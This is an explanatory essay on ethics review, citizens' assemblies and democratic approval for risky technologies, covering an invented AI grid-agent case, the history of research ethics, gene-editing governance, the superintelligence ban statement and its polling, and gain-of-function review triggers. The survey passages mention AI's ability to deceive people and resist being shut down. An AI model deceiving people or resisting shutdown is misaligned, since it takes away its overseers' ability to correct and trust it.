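# Ethics review and public decision-making for advanced AI and other technologies with uncertain, severe risks

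## Ethics review, public deliberation and the problem of timing

Some people propose that research with severe or unpredictable consequences should go through three procedures before anyone uses its results: an ethics review by a committee, deliberation by members of the public, and a decision by a body with a democratic mandate on whether the project may go ahead. For AI, use includes use inside the company that built the system. Governments have tried parts of this arrangement for nuclear power, genetics, reproductive medicine and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). A public statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, contains a related demand for scientific consensus and strong public support before anyone develops superintelligence (AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially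 all cognitive tasks).

### Three procedures and three answers

In ethics review, a committee examines a research project and can approve it, require changes or refuse it. The members are mostly experts, and they judge one project at a time, based on its designers' description.

In public deliberation, members of the public hear evidence, argue with one another and reach a considered judgement. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly, a group of usually 50 to 200 people whom the organisers choose by lottery, a method called sortition. The organisers typically send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations at random, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, adjusting it so that the final group matches the population on traits such as age, gender and region. The members question experts with opposing views, discuss the matter in facilitated groups, and vote on recommendations, which are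 only advisory in most modern assemblies. An assembly costs more than a poll, but it is meant to show what people would think if they had time to study the question, rather than what they think now.

A democratic decision is a yes or no from someone with a public mandate, such as a parliament, an elected minister or the voters in a referendum.

These procedures may lead to different conclusions even if everyone does the job properly, as an invented case shows. Suppose a company wants a general-purpose AI agent to run the electricity grid of a region with two million people, including the choice of who loses power in a shortage. It plans a one-year trial with a university. The university's ethics committee considers the research participants, forty control-room engineers whose every keystroke the system will record. It asks for a clearer consent form and a right to withdraw, then approves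 the trial. A citizens' assembly of 100 residents spends four weekends on the plan. Its members like the promise of cheaper power, but they do not want a machine choosing which districts lose it, and 71 of them vote against the trial unless a human makes that choice. The regional parliament reads both reports. Because the grid is short of engineers and last winter's blackouts were a political disaster, it votes to go ahead without the assembly's condition.

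Nobody in this case made a mistake. The committee judged how the company would treat its research participants, the assembly judged what residents could accept on reflection, and the parliament weighed the plan against the region's other problems. The disagreement could also have gone the other way. If the company had refused to let engineers opt out of the recording, the committee would have stopped a trial that the other two bodies might have welcomed. So when a developer reports that a project "passed ethics review", the public learns little about whether it would want the project.

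### Where ethics review came from

The committee's narrow view in this example goes back to a criminal trial. On 9 December 1946, an American military tribunal opened proceedings against 23 leading German physicians and administrators in a case that covered medical experiments on concentration camp prisoners. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Nuremberg Code*, several of the doctors argued that their experiments differed little from earlier German and American ones, and that no international law separated legal from illegal experiments. Leo Alexander, an American doctor working with the prosecution, responded with a six-point memorandum defining legitimate research. In their verdict of 19 August 1947, the judges revised these into ten points, which became the Nuremberg Code.

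The Code begins by calling the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential". The subject must be free to end the experiment, and the degree of risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. Society appears in the Code as a beneficiary, since an experiment should yield "fruitful results for the good of society". None of the ten points concerns harm that the results might later do to people outside the experiment.

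The Code did not provide for a committee either. It made whoever runs the experiment personally responsible for the quality of consent. Committees came later, as institutions lost confidence in that arrangement. *Regulatory History*, a chapter from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes how they developed in the United States. The National Institutes of Health set up an ethics committee for its own clinical centre in 1953–54. In 1963 researchers in New York injected live cancer cells into poor elderly patients without their consent. After reports of this and similar cases, the US Public Health Service in 1966 required every institution that received its grants to establish a review committee. Federal regulations followed in 1974, and the committees soon took their present name, institutional review boards (IRBs). The Declaration of Helsinki, an international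 set of principles for medical research, dates from 1964 and introduced independent ethics committees in its 1975 revision, according to the World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*. The US regulations had roots in both the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Protection for Human Research Subjects* notes.

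Early ethics committees had a mixed record even at protecting research subjects. At the Willowbrook State School in New York, researchers infected children with hepatitis between 1956 and 1972. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors observed several hundred Black men with syphilis for four decades and withheld treatment, even after the discovery of penicillin. According to the National Academies, an ethics committee had reviewed Willowbrook, and Tuskegee had apparently been reviewed too. Neither study stopped until journalists reported on it and the public reacted. In these cases, a committee and the public judged the same project differently.

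The reforms responded to wrongs done to research subjects, so the committees unsurprisingly look mainly at research subjects. Under the federal rule in the eCFR, the online code of regulations, US boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes the same emphasis on individuals over wider social impact in the ethics review of language-technology research. The committee in the invented case was doing what it was set up to do when it considered forty engineers and left out two million residents.

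### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if a committee or an assembly had the job of judging a technology's effects on society, it would need to know those effects while it could still act on them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology, and he argued that these two conditions tend to hold at different times.

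A new technology is easy to change because few people depend on it and little money is at stake. But its effects are hard to foresee, because they come largely from the products companies make with it, how widely they sell them and how people adjust their lives around them, and none of this has happened yet. By the time the effects are visible, firms, workers and users have an interest in keeping things as they are. Collingridge called this problem the dilemma of control. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) quotes his summary of the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

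In the grid example, the region only has to cancel a contract to drop the AI agent before the trial, but at that point nobody knows how the agent will behave in a once-in-thirty-years ice storm. Fifteen years later the region may know, but by then the old control rooms will have closed and the engineers who could run the grid by hand will have retired.

AI research has the same problem on a smaller scale. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed researchers in language technology and received 48 complete responses, mostly from Europe and North America. Respondents who thought about misuse at particular stages did so mainly when choosing an idea and writing up the paper, and much less after submission. Yet potential harms are often clearer once the code, data or model exists. The sample is small and self-selected, so it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is.

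*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that the dilemma is less severe in practice than in its starkest version. Industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks fairly well since the 1970s, for reasons that differ from case to case. Sometimes a new technology does harm by a familiar route, such as air pollution, and regulators can act on what they already know. In aviation and nuclear power, knowledge is weaker, but a limited number of competent operators can build several layers of protection into the system. Research can be a good place to intervene even when knowledge is very poor, because funders can attach conditions, researchers form small networks, and a moratorium (a temporary halt) is feasible. Scientists and funders paused early work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, while experts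 assessed the danger, and then resumed it with tighter laboratory rules.

This last point favours the proposal, since ethics review also acts at the research stage. But the argument applies poorly to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because private companies build these systems and public funders mostly lack leverage over them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* itself lists AI among the hard cases, technologies so loosely defined that a rule aimed at "AI" may cover harmless things and miss dangerous ones. It also concedes that the research-stage successes might have been luck, since the absence of a disaster from recombinant DNA does not prove that the assessment was sound.

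Collingridge offered remedies along with his dilemma, and Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many writers cite the dilemma and ignore the remedies. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose failures people can survive and correct, and favouring many small units over a few huge ones. For the grid, this might mean running the agent in one district first and paying to keep a manual control room staffed. That expense recurs every year and in most years will look like waste, but it lets the region reverse its decision at a price it can afford.

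Timing matters for public deliberation too, because a single vote could come too early to rest on anything but guesses, or too late to affect the real choice. Holding the discussion early does not necessarily solve this. Genus and Stirling observe that critics have found public engagement exercises marginal, with the key commitments made elsewhere and often even earlier.

### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

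"Not enough is known" can describe quite different situations, and different people should judge them. The most useful classification comes from Andy Stirling, a science policy scholar at the University of Sussex. It builds on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risks that people can measure and uncertainties that they cannot. Stirling's *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise* sorts situations by what people know about outcomes and what they know about likelihoods.

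| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Some basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

The grid agent's error in forecasting tomorrow's demand is a risk in this strict sense, because engineers know what a bad forecast does and can use thousands of ordinary days to estimate how often one occurs.

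A hostile government could trick the agent into blacking out the whole region. This is an uncertainty because, although the outcome is easy to picture, there is no series of past cases from which to estimate how likely it is, and the attacker will adapt to the defences.

Ambiguity arises when the agent cuts power to an industrial estate to keep homes warm. Engineers may predict quite well how often this will happen, even though residents and factory workers disagree about whether it is a benefit or a harm.

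Ignorance is harder to illustrate, because anything that someone can describe in advance is no longer an example of it. Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* gives the past example of CFCs, chemicals that people thought safe until scientists found that they were damaging the ozone layer. In the grid case, engineers might discover after six years that agents in neighbouring regions have been reacting to one another in a way that slowly ruins the transformers, a risk that nobody had listed when the parliament voted.

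Experts often treat uncertainty as if it were risk, and their estimates can be badly wrong as a result. Models used in nuclear regulation implied that a given reactor would have a large radioactive release less than once in a million years. Counting Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011, Stirling puts the observed rate at more than once in 4,000 reactor-years, or about once a decade across the world's roughly 400 reactors. The three Fukushima meltdowns had a common cause, so this is closer to two accidents than four, but a 250-fold gap is still very hard to explain by bad luck.

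*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by contrast, treats much the same history of nuclear power as a safety success, because it counts deaths. For Chernobyl, it gives about 35 deaths soon after the accident and a projected 4,000 or so from later cancers. For Fukushima, it gives almost none from radiation and roughly fifty from the evacuation. It estimates that US coal-fired power caused 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Both readings can be correct. Whether to count releases, deaths or abandoned towns is a case of ambiguity, which more measurement will not settle. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies and found that, taken together, they could support almost any ranking.

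Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, dispute this map because they hold that a person can always put a number on an unknown and must do so to compare options coherently. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018) acknowledge this view in *Towards inclusive social appraisal* and reply that giving a single probability, when neither history nor models support one, implies knowledge that nobody has. Even if the Bayesians are right, ambiguity remains, because someone who can put a number on every outcome still has to decide which outcomes are bad and how bad they are.

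The public can therefore contribute usefully early on, before anyone can forecast the effects. Writing about synthetic biology, Stirling and colleagues consider public involvement essential in the first steps of an assessment, when people decide what problem the technology should solve, what the alternatives are and what they want to protect. They find it much harder to involve the public in calculating probabilities. The grid assembly would not need to know the agent's failure rate to say that a human must choose who loses power.

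For AI, most of the important questions lie outside the "risk" corner of the table. *AI under great uncertainty* argues that public policy on AI consists of decisions under great uncertainty, and policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when the possible outcomes, or their probabilities, are unknown or disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with contributions from more than 100 experts, gathers the evidence on capabilities and risks, but evidence on risks still arrives more slowly than new capabilities do. As of December 2026, AI agents can finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer, and the leading companies rely on AI for a growing part of their own research. These companies also have stronger, unreleased models, so a public decision that waits for a product launch may come after the model is already in use.

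## Should the public decide? The case for and against

A public decision made before a product launches has to rest on thin evidence, which may seem a good reason to leave it to specialists. The main arguments for involving the public anyway come from the philosophers Sven Ove Hansson and Philip Kitcher and the political scientist Robert Dahl.

Their arguments concern who governs a technology. People use the phrase "democratising AI" for this and for other aims. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. These aims can conflict. A company that lets anyone download a powerful model spreads its use about as widely as possible, but may do so against the wishes of most voters.

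### Three arguments for a public decision

Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, begins with the individual. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) he holds that everyone has a prima facie right (one that other considerations can override) not to have others put them in danger. Drivers endanger one another every day, and this is acceptable, roughly, because the practice is fair and each of them gains from it. An argument for a public decision on these lines goes as follows:

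1. Nobody may put others at risk unless the risk belongs to a fair social practice that benefits those others too.
2. Whoever develops a hazardous technology puts others at risk, and often keeps a large share of the profit.
3. Developers are poor judges of whether this is fair, because they have a profit to protect and know less about other people's interests than those people do.
4. So the people at risk should have a say in whether the technology goes into use.

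This supports giving the public a say, but not giving each person a veto. In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), Hansson himself warns against applying the medical rule of informed consent to collective decisions. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one, but if any resident could block a bridge, few towns would have bridges. Individual consent, which is central to the Nuremberg Code, therefore does not work for decisions that affect a whole population, and some people will always bear risks that they voted against.

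Dahl's argument is about experts. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he complained that Americans had in effect handed their nuclear strategy to a small group of officials and specialists. He called this "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, who rule because they supposedly know best. His case against it, applied to risk, is roughly this:

1. Anyone who declares a risk acceptable makes a technical judgement about what may happen and a moral judgement about how much danger a benefit is worth.
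2. Specialists may be far better than other people at the technical judgement.
3. Nothing in their training makes them better at the moral one.
4. So technical knowledge does not entitle specialists to make the whole decision.

Suppose engineers establish that a medical AI halves waiting times but misses one tumour in 200 that a doctor would have caught. Further measurement cannot settle whether patients should accept that trade-off. Appealing to the moral expertise of professional ethicists is unlikely to settle it either, because they disagree with one another about as much as other people do. A society that wanted to put the wisest people in charge would first need an agreed way of finding them.

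Dahl's argument rules out government by experts, but it does not show that ordinary citizens must decide each case. A parliament that takes expert advice and then votes would satisfy it. Dahl also accepted that citizens may delegate a task to specialists as long as they can take it back. In a later book, *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he went further and suggested a "minipopulus", much like a modern citizens' assembly, in which perhaps a thousand citizens chosen by lot would study a single issue for about a year.

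In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher asks which research a society should do. He assumes that science has no internal standard for ranking the truths it could look for, so the importance of a question depends partly on what people need and care about. He also assumes that people's existing preferences are a poor guide, since most people do not know what research could deliver or what others need from it. Kitcher concludes that research is "well-ordered" when its priorities match those that citizens would choose after learning the facts and listening to one another. He applies the same test to the limits on experimental methods and to the use of results, so it covers the decision to deploy a technology.

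Kitcher's standard depends on what an informed public would decide, so a society could in principle meet it without asking anyone. He explicitly rejects putting research priorities to a simple vote, which he fears would lead to a tyranny of the ignorant. But if the public never discusses those priorities, a laboratory director can always say that an informed public would have backed the laboratory's plans. A real assembly is an imperfect test of such claims, though it is hard to think of a better one.

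### Ignorance, delay and precaution

The most familiar objection is that the public does not know enough. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tested 2,000 US adults on what AI can already do. Only 24% got at least 12 of 16 answers right. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to resist being shut down.

Defenders of a public decision can reply that many elected politicians might not score much better, and that members of an assembly hear evidence before they vote. They can also point to Bryson Gillette's results, in which 72% of high scorers, compared with 49% of low scorers, thought that superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until someone has confirmed that it is controllable and safe. If knowledge caused this difference, the public is more permissive now than it would be if it knew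 more.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The pollsters counted the belief that AI can deceive people and resist a shutdown as knowledge, so respondents who were already worried were more likely to score highly. Other measures of familiarity suggest the opposite. Of the respondents who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. The survey cannot show what Americans would think if they knew more, but an assembly could at least try to find out.

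Delay is a more serious objection, because it applies even to a perfectly informed public. In the same survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and if AI does cure diseases, some patients it could have saved will die during each year of review. Whether the delay is justified depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a technology would save 20,000 lives a year but might cause an accident that kills 20 million people. Counting only lives, a one-year delay prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, if it lowers the probability of the accident by more than 0.1 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but a reviewer facing deep uncertainty may have no idea whether a year of hearings would achieve it. It probably won't if nobody uses the year to test the system or build safeguards. For a technology whose failures are small and easy to correct,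 the benefits of going ahead will usually outweigh any harm a review could prevent.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacks the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any step that could cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe. He argues that every option carries some risk of serious harm, so the principle forbids all of them, including doing nothing. A government that rejects nuclear power out of caution may burn more coal, which also kills people. A region that rejects the AI agent for its electricity grid keeps its shortage of engineers and may have another winter of blackouts. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people concentrate on some dangers, often the new or vivid ones, and forget the rest.

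A rule about who decides avoids the objection, because an assembly or a parliament can compare the dangers of acting with the dangers of waiting. The objection does apply to the proposal's default, which keeps a technology out of use until the public approves it. That default treats waiting as the safer course, which is sometimes false. Sunstein himself accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where the worst outcome is disastrous and nobody can assign probabilities, provided that regulators also consider the cost of precautions and any disasters the precautions might cause. The default is therefore easier to defend for a few extreme technologies than for AI products in general.

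### Himmelreich's case against participation

The philosopher Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes having more people take part in more decisions about AI. He thinks such participation is poorly justified because it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy. He also argues that it duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in a way that leads to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

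Much of this is persuasive for everyday AI. A company does not need a mandate from voters to choose an algorithm for sorting holiday photographs. If a lender's software treats a minority unfairly, a court would probably help the victims more than a majority vote would. Public participation also takes too much time for any country to use it for every AI system. The imagined grid assembly, with 100 members meeting over four weekends, would take 800 person-days for a single project, and people with small children or night shifts would find it hardest to attend.

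Some of these objections are weaker for technologies that could harm millions of people. Someone who cannot avoid a danger by declining to buy the product is more like a citizen under a law than a customer, so the demand for legitimacy seems real. The charge of duplication depends on whether existing institutions already do the job, and US institutional review boards do not under their present rules. But Himmelreich could answer that a better regulator would fill this gap at lower cost than an assembly, which is hard to disprove in general. His alternative is also compatible with one version of the proposal, in which an elected body or an accountable agency makes the final decision and public deliberation informs it.

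In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to eight common arguments against democratising AI, which they consider plausible at first sight but mistaken. They accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks. In an article for Publix, a German journalism organisation, Zimmermann makes a point close to Dahl's: good collective decisions about AI need value judgements from society as well as technical expertise. Himmelreich can accept this, so the remaining disagreement is about whether citizens should supply those judgements directly or through officials they can hold to account.

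### People abroad and people not yet born

Hansson's argument implies that everyone at risk should have a say, but elections and assemblies usually include only the residents or citizens of one country. Political theorists call the question of whom to include the boundary problem. The "all-affected" principle would include everyone whose interests a decision affects, which for frontier AI could mean almost everyone alive. The narrower "all-subjected" principle would include only those whom the decision legally binds. This keeps the electorate manageable, but it lets one country's voters accept a danger on behalf of the rest of the world.

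Heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos so that descendants can inherit the change, also raises the problem across generations. The people with most at stake do not yet exist, so they cannot consent to the editing of an ancestor's genes or request it. Refusing to allow it would not serve all of them, because some would presumably be glad to escape a fatal disease.

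Neither group can object that a public decision treats them worse than the usual alternative, in which a company decides without consulting them. But their claims show that a majority vote in one country is not enough to make a risk fair. It may need to be combined with legal limits on what the majority can accept, consultation with other governments, and a preference for options that later generations can reverse. None of these measures fully replaces having a vote, and nothing can for people who do not exist yet.

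### "Broad societal consensus" on gene editing

In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. In its closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organising committee judged any clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible until researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Any use also needed regulatory oversight.

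The public condition was ambitious, and the committee left most of it undefined. It was unclear whether the consensus had to be national or global, because the committee recognised each nation's authority over its own territory but also wrote that all nations share the human genome and that genetic changes would not stay within one country. The committee called for an international forum that would include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and members of the general public, among others. The forum was to discuss, recommend and coordinate, but the committee gave nobody the job of determining whether consensus existed.

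The condition soon began to weaken. In February 2017 the two US academies behind the summit published a more permissive report. It concluded that heritable editing might be permissible one day, under tight restrictions and only to prevent serious diseases and disabilities, according to KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017). The academies' conditions included continuing public participation, but not consensus. Marcy Darnovsky, who runs a watchdog group on genetics, doubted that the line between treating disease and enhancing healthy people would hold.

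In November 2018, as the second summit met in Hong Kong, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had ignored both of the 2015 conditions, since safety was unresolved and no society had agreed to the procedure. Other scientists condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The court found that he and his collaborators had forged ethics-review documents, which suggests that he thought it useful to appear to have approval.

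The summit's organisers responded at once in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). They called the procedure irresponsible and cited an inadequate medical reason, a poorly designed protocol, a failure to protect the research subjects and a lack of transparency. They did not mention the lack of societal consensus, nor did they include consensus in their criteria for acceptable future use, which covered independent oversight, compelling medical need, the lack of reasonable alternatives, long-term follow-up and "attention to societal effects". The committee expected public acceptability to vary between jurisdictions and thought it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Five of its 14 members, including the chair, David Baltimore, had also signed the 2015 statement.

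This change has a reasonable defence. Some people object to any editing of embryos on religious or moral grounds, and discussion is unlikely to persuade all of them. If consensus means that hardly anyone dissents, a lasting minority can make a conditional ban permanent. But the committee left the condition out without explaining why, and did not argue for a lower threshold, such as a majority vote after public debate.

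In 2019, three members of the 2015 committee who were not on the 2018 one, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and Paul Berg, published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* in *Nature* with 15 colleagues. They proposed instead that countries voluntarily halt clinical uses for a fixed period. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, evaluated the case openly and established that its own society broadly agreed. This at least makes each national government responsible for checking whether its society broadly agrees. Other countries would be consulted but could not stop the decision.

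Since then, there has been more progress on the scientific condition than on the public one. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that two new studies edited human embryos with unprecedented precision using base editing, which can change a single letter of DNA. The biologist Amander Clark, who was not involved, said she had considered gene editing in human embryos "a non-starter" six years earlier, but that therapeutic use in IVF embryos now seemed possible again. Significant obstacles to safe use remain. The practice is illegal in 70 countries, and Hunt reports that it is unclear how much the public supports it. The difference in progress is not surprising, because laboratories have funding, staff and professional rewards for solving the safety problem, while nobody has had comparable resources for finding out what societies think.

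South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council included a section on heritable genome editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, legal scholars, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns and called for wider consultation. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026, the start of a broader consultation on whether the practice could ever become acceptable and what safeguards it would need. It is not yet clear whether the council will treat the outcome as a condition for allowing the practice or only as advice.

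### "Strong public buy-in" for superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute proposed a similar pair of conditions for AI. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in" (plex, 2025). It later gathered more than 70,000 signatures. Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

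These signatories want the public's agreement before anyone builds the technology, whereas the 2015 committee required it only for clinical use and allowed laboratory research to continue. Requiring agreement this early rules out a vote after internal use has begun, but it raises the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, because people must decide when they know least about the technology.

The Institute launched the statement together with the Bryson Gillette survey, which was conducted online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The sample was weighted to represent US adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The survey described superhuman AI to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that proponents expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks", which is fairly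 even-handed. But they were also told that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have made some respondents more cautious.

Bryson Gillette then sorted people by how they thought the technology should be developed:

| View on superhuman AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Never, or only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 64% |
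| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The headline figure of 64% combines two different opinions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, while 34% would allow it after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. (Transformer discloses that the Institute funds its publisher.) Only the 34% chose something like the statement's position, in which the ban ends once the technology is safe, while the 30% want a stronger ban.

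The 5% figure also needs care. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes it once as the share who want development "as quickly as possible" and once as support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". These are not the same, since roughly another 11% favoured normal business processes, and some of them may well regard this as the status quo. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the online version of the launch press release, quotes the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, saying that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. This counts everyone outside the 5% as an opponent of a race, including people who had ambiguous views or were unsure.

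Even with these corrections, opponents of unconditional development outnumber supporters four to one. Later polling is consistent with this. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

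These polls measure opinion, not consent. Someone who consents to a risk knows what the risk is, can refuse it, and understands that their answer will authorise something. The respondents were reacting to a short description of a hypothetical technology, and their answers authorised nothing. Their opinions about policy were also not very consistent. Majorities supported slow and heavily regulated development, but the three most popular approaches included both "regulation like software" and "regulation like pharmaceuticals". Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least some must have supported both. Such inconsistency is common when pollsters ask about each policy separately, and it is one reason to let people deliberate before treating their answers as a decision.

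Still, a poll can be better evidence that the public does not consent to a technology than that it does. If 64% of people reject the technology under present conditions, it would be strange to claim that it has strong public support. But if a future poll found 64% in favour, developers should not be able to treat that result as permission, because the same doubts about information and authority would apply.

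Supporters and critics of the statement disagree about how much of this its supporters needed to work out beforehand. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who signed it, recounts the dispute in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called the statement counterproductive. He argued that any workable version would require a global authority with dangerous powers, and he did not see how existing research could continue under a rule that superintelligence must wait "until proven safe". Tegmark replied that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

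Tegmark's comparison works well for the ban but less well for the conditions for lifting it. Campaigners against child labour did not propose to allow it again once the public supported it, so they never had to say who would judge public opinion. The *Statement on Superintelligence* includes such a condition but names nobody to apply it. Mowshowitz regards the statement as a way of making shared concern visible, with detailed policy to follow. On that reading the omission is forgivable, but it would become a serious gap if a government adopted the text as a rule.

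Even a panel of experts would find it difficult to certify that the scientific condition had been met. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and expects that developers could at best reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If he is right, Dahl's argument applies again. Experts could estimate the remaining risk, but they would have no special authority to call it acceptable, so that part of the scientific condition would be for the public to decide.

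Several bodies could judge whether the public condition is met. A parliament can hold a clear vote, and a government can organise a referendum, but neither represents people in other countries. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, and a commenter on plex's post guessed that opinion elsewhere is similar. Bryson Gillette's respondents preferred to have international scientific organisations and national regulators decide whether and how advanced AI is developed, and AI companies came fourth. Dahl would not object to such an arrangement if voters could revoke it, but voters in any one country would find it hard to control an international scientific body.

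Without a named judge, whoever wants the project can choose the most convenient measure. In the grid case, the company could cite a poll showing that residents want cheaper power, the assembly could cite its 71 votes against the trial, and the parliament could cite its election. Developers would also have a reason to try to sway public opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, remembers colleagues there saying they needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because otherwise people would be angry and would not let the company build it.

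## Deciding what must be reviewed, and at what stage

AI developers start far more projects than any committee or assembly could examine, so a review scheme needs a trigger, a rule that picks out the projects that require review. The main candidates for a trigger are the research topic, the computing power used in training, the system's measured capabilities and its intended use. The scheme also needs at least one stage gate, a point at which work stops until the project meets set conditions.

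### Lists of topics

If the rules list sensitive topics, researchers can look up whether their work is covered. China, for example, requires a second review for a list of activities. But whoever writes the list has to foresee which work will be dangerous. US rules on gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous, show how difficult this is.

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced case-by-case review. A broader policy followed in 2024 and was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. In an executive order that month, the White House promised stricter rules within a few months. The magazine Reason (2025)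 reported that the deadlines had passed without new rules. The new policy did not come out until July 2026.

People also argued for years about what the 2014 pause covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, describes experiments that produced hybrid coronaviruses in a Wuhan laboratory. Two people involved in the funding, Peter Daszak and Anthony Fauci, separately told Congress that the work did not meet the definition in the pause. Some of the hybrids later proved more harmful to mice carrying human genes, and critics called the testimony false. Whatever the origin of Covid-19, which remains unproven, it is a bad sign for a review trigger if experts still disagree years later about whether it applied.

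The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven research outcomes instead of named pathogens, and describes itself as a shift from lists to risk. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Research counts as dangerous if it is intended to achieve one of these outcomes, does achieve one, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and if it could also do significant harm to society. The government will not fund such research. If a project only might produce one of the outcomes, an independent federal body reviews it, normally within 90 days, before any money is paid.

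The lead researcher first declares in writing whether the project meets the definition of dangerous research, which would trigger review. The federal body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year, and a false one can lead to the loss of federal funding for up to five years. Researchers must also keep checking as they work. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. These duties would be useful in any field where results are hard to predict, including AI.

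Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of such experiments, welcomes the review of borderline cases. He argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that no number of lists can cover everything the life sciences will produce. Other specialists think the policy covers too much. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports warnings that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Both concerns seem reasonable, since a definition broad enough to include unforeseen dangers will also include a good deal of useful work.

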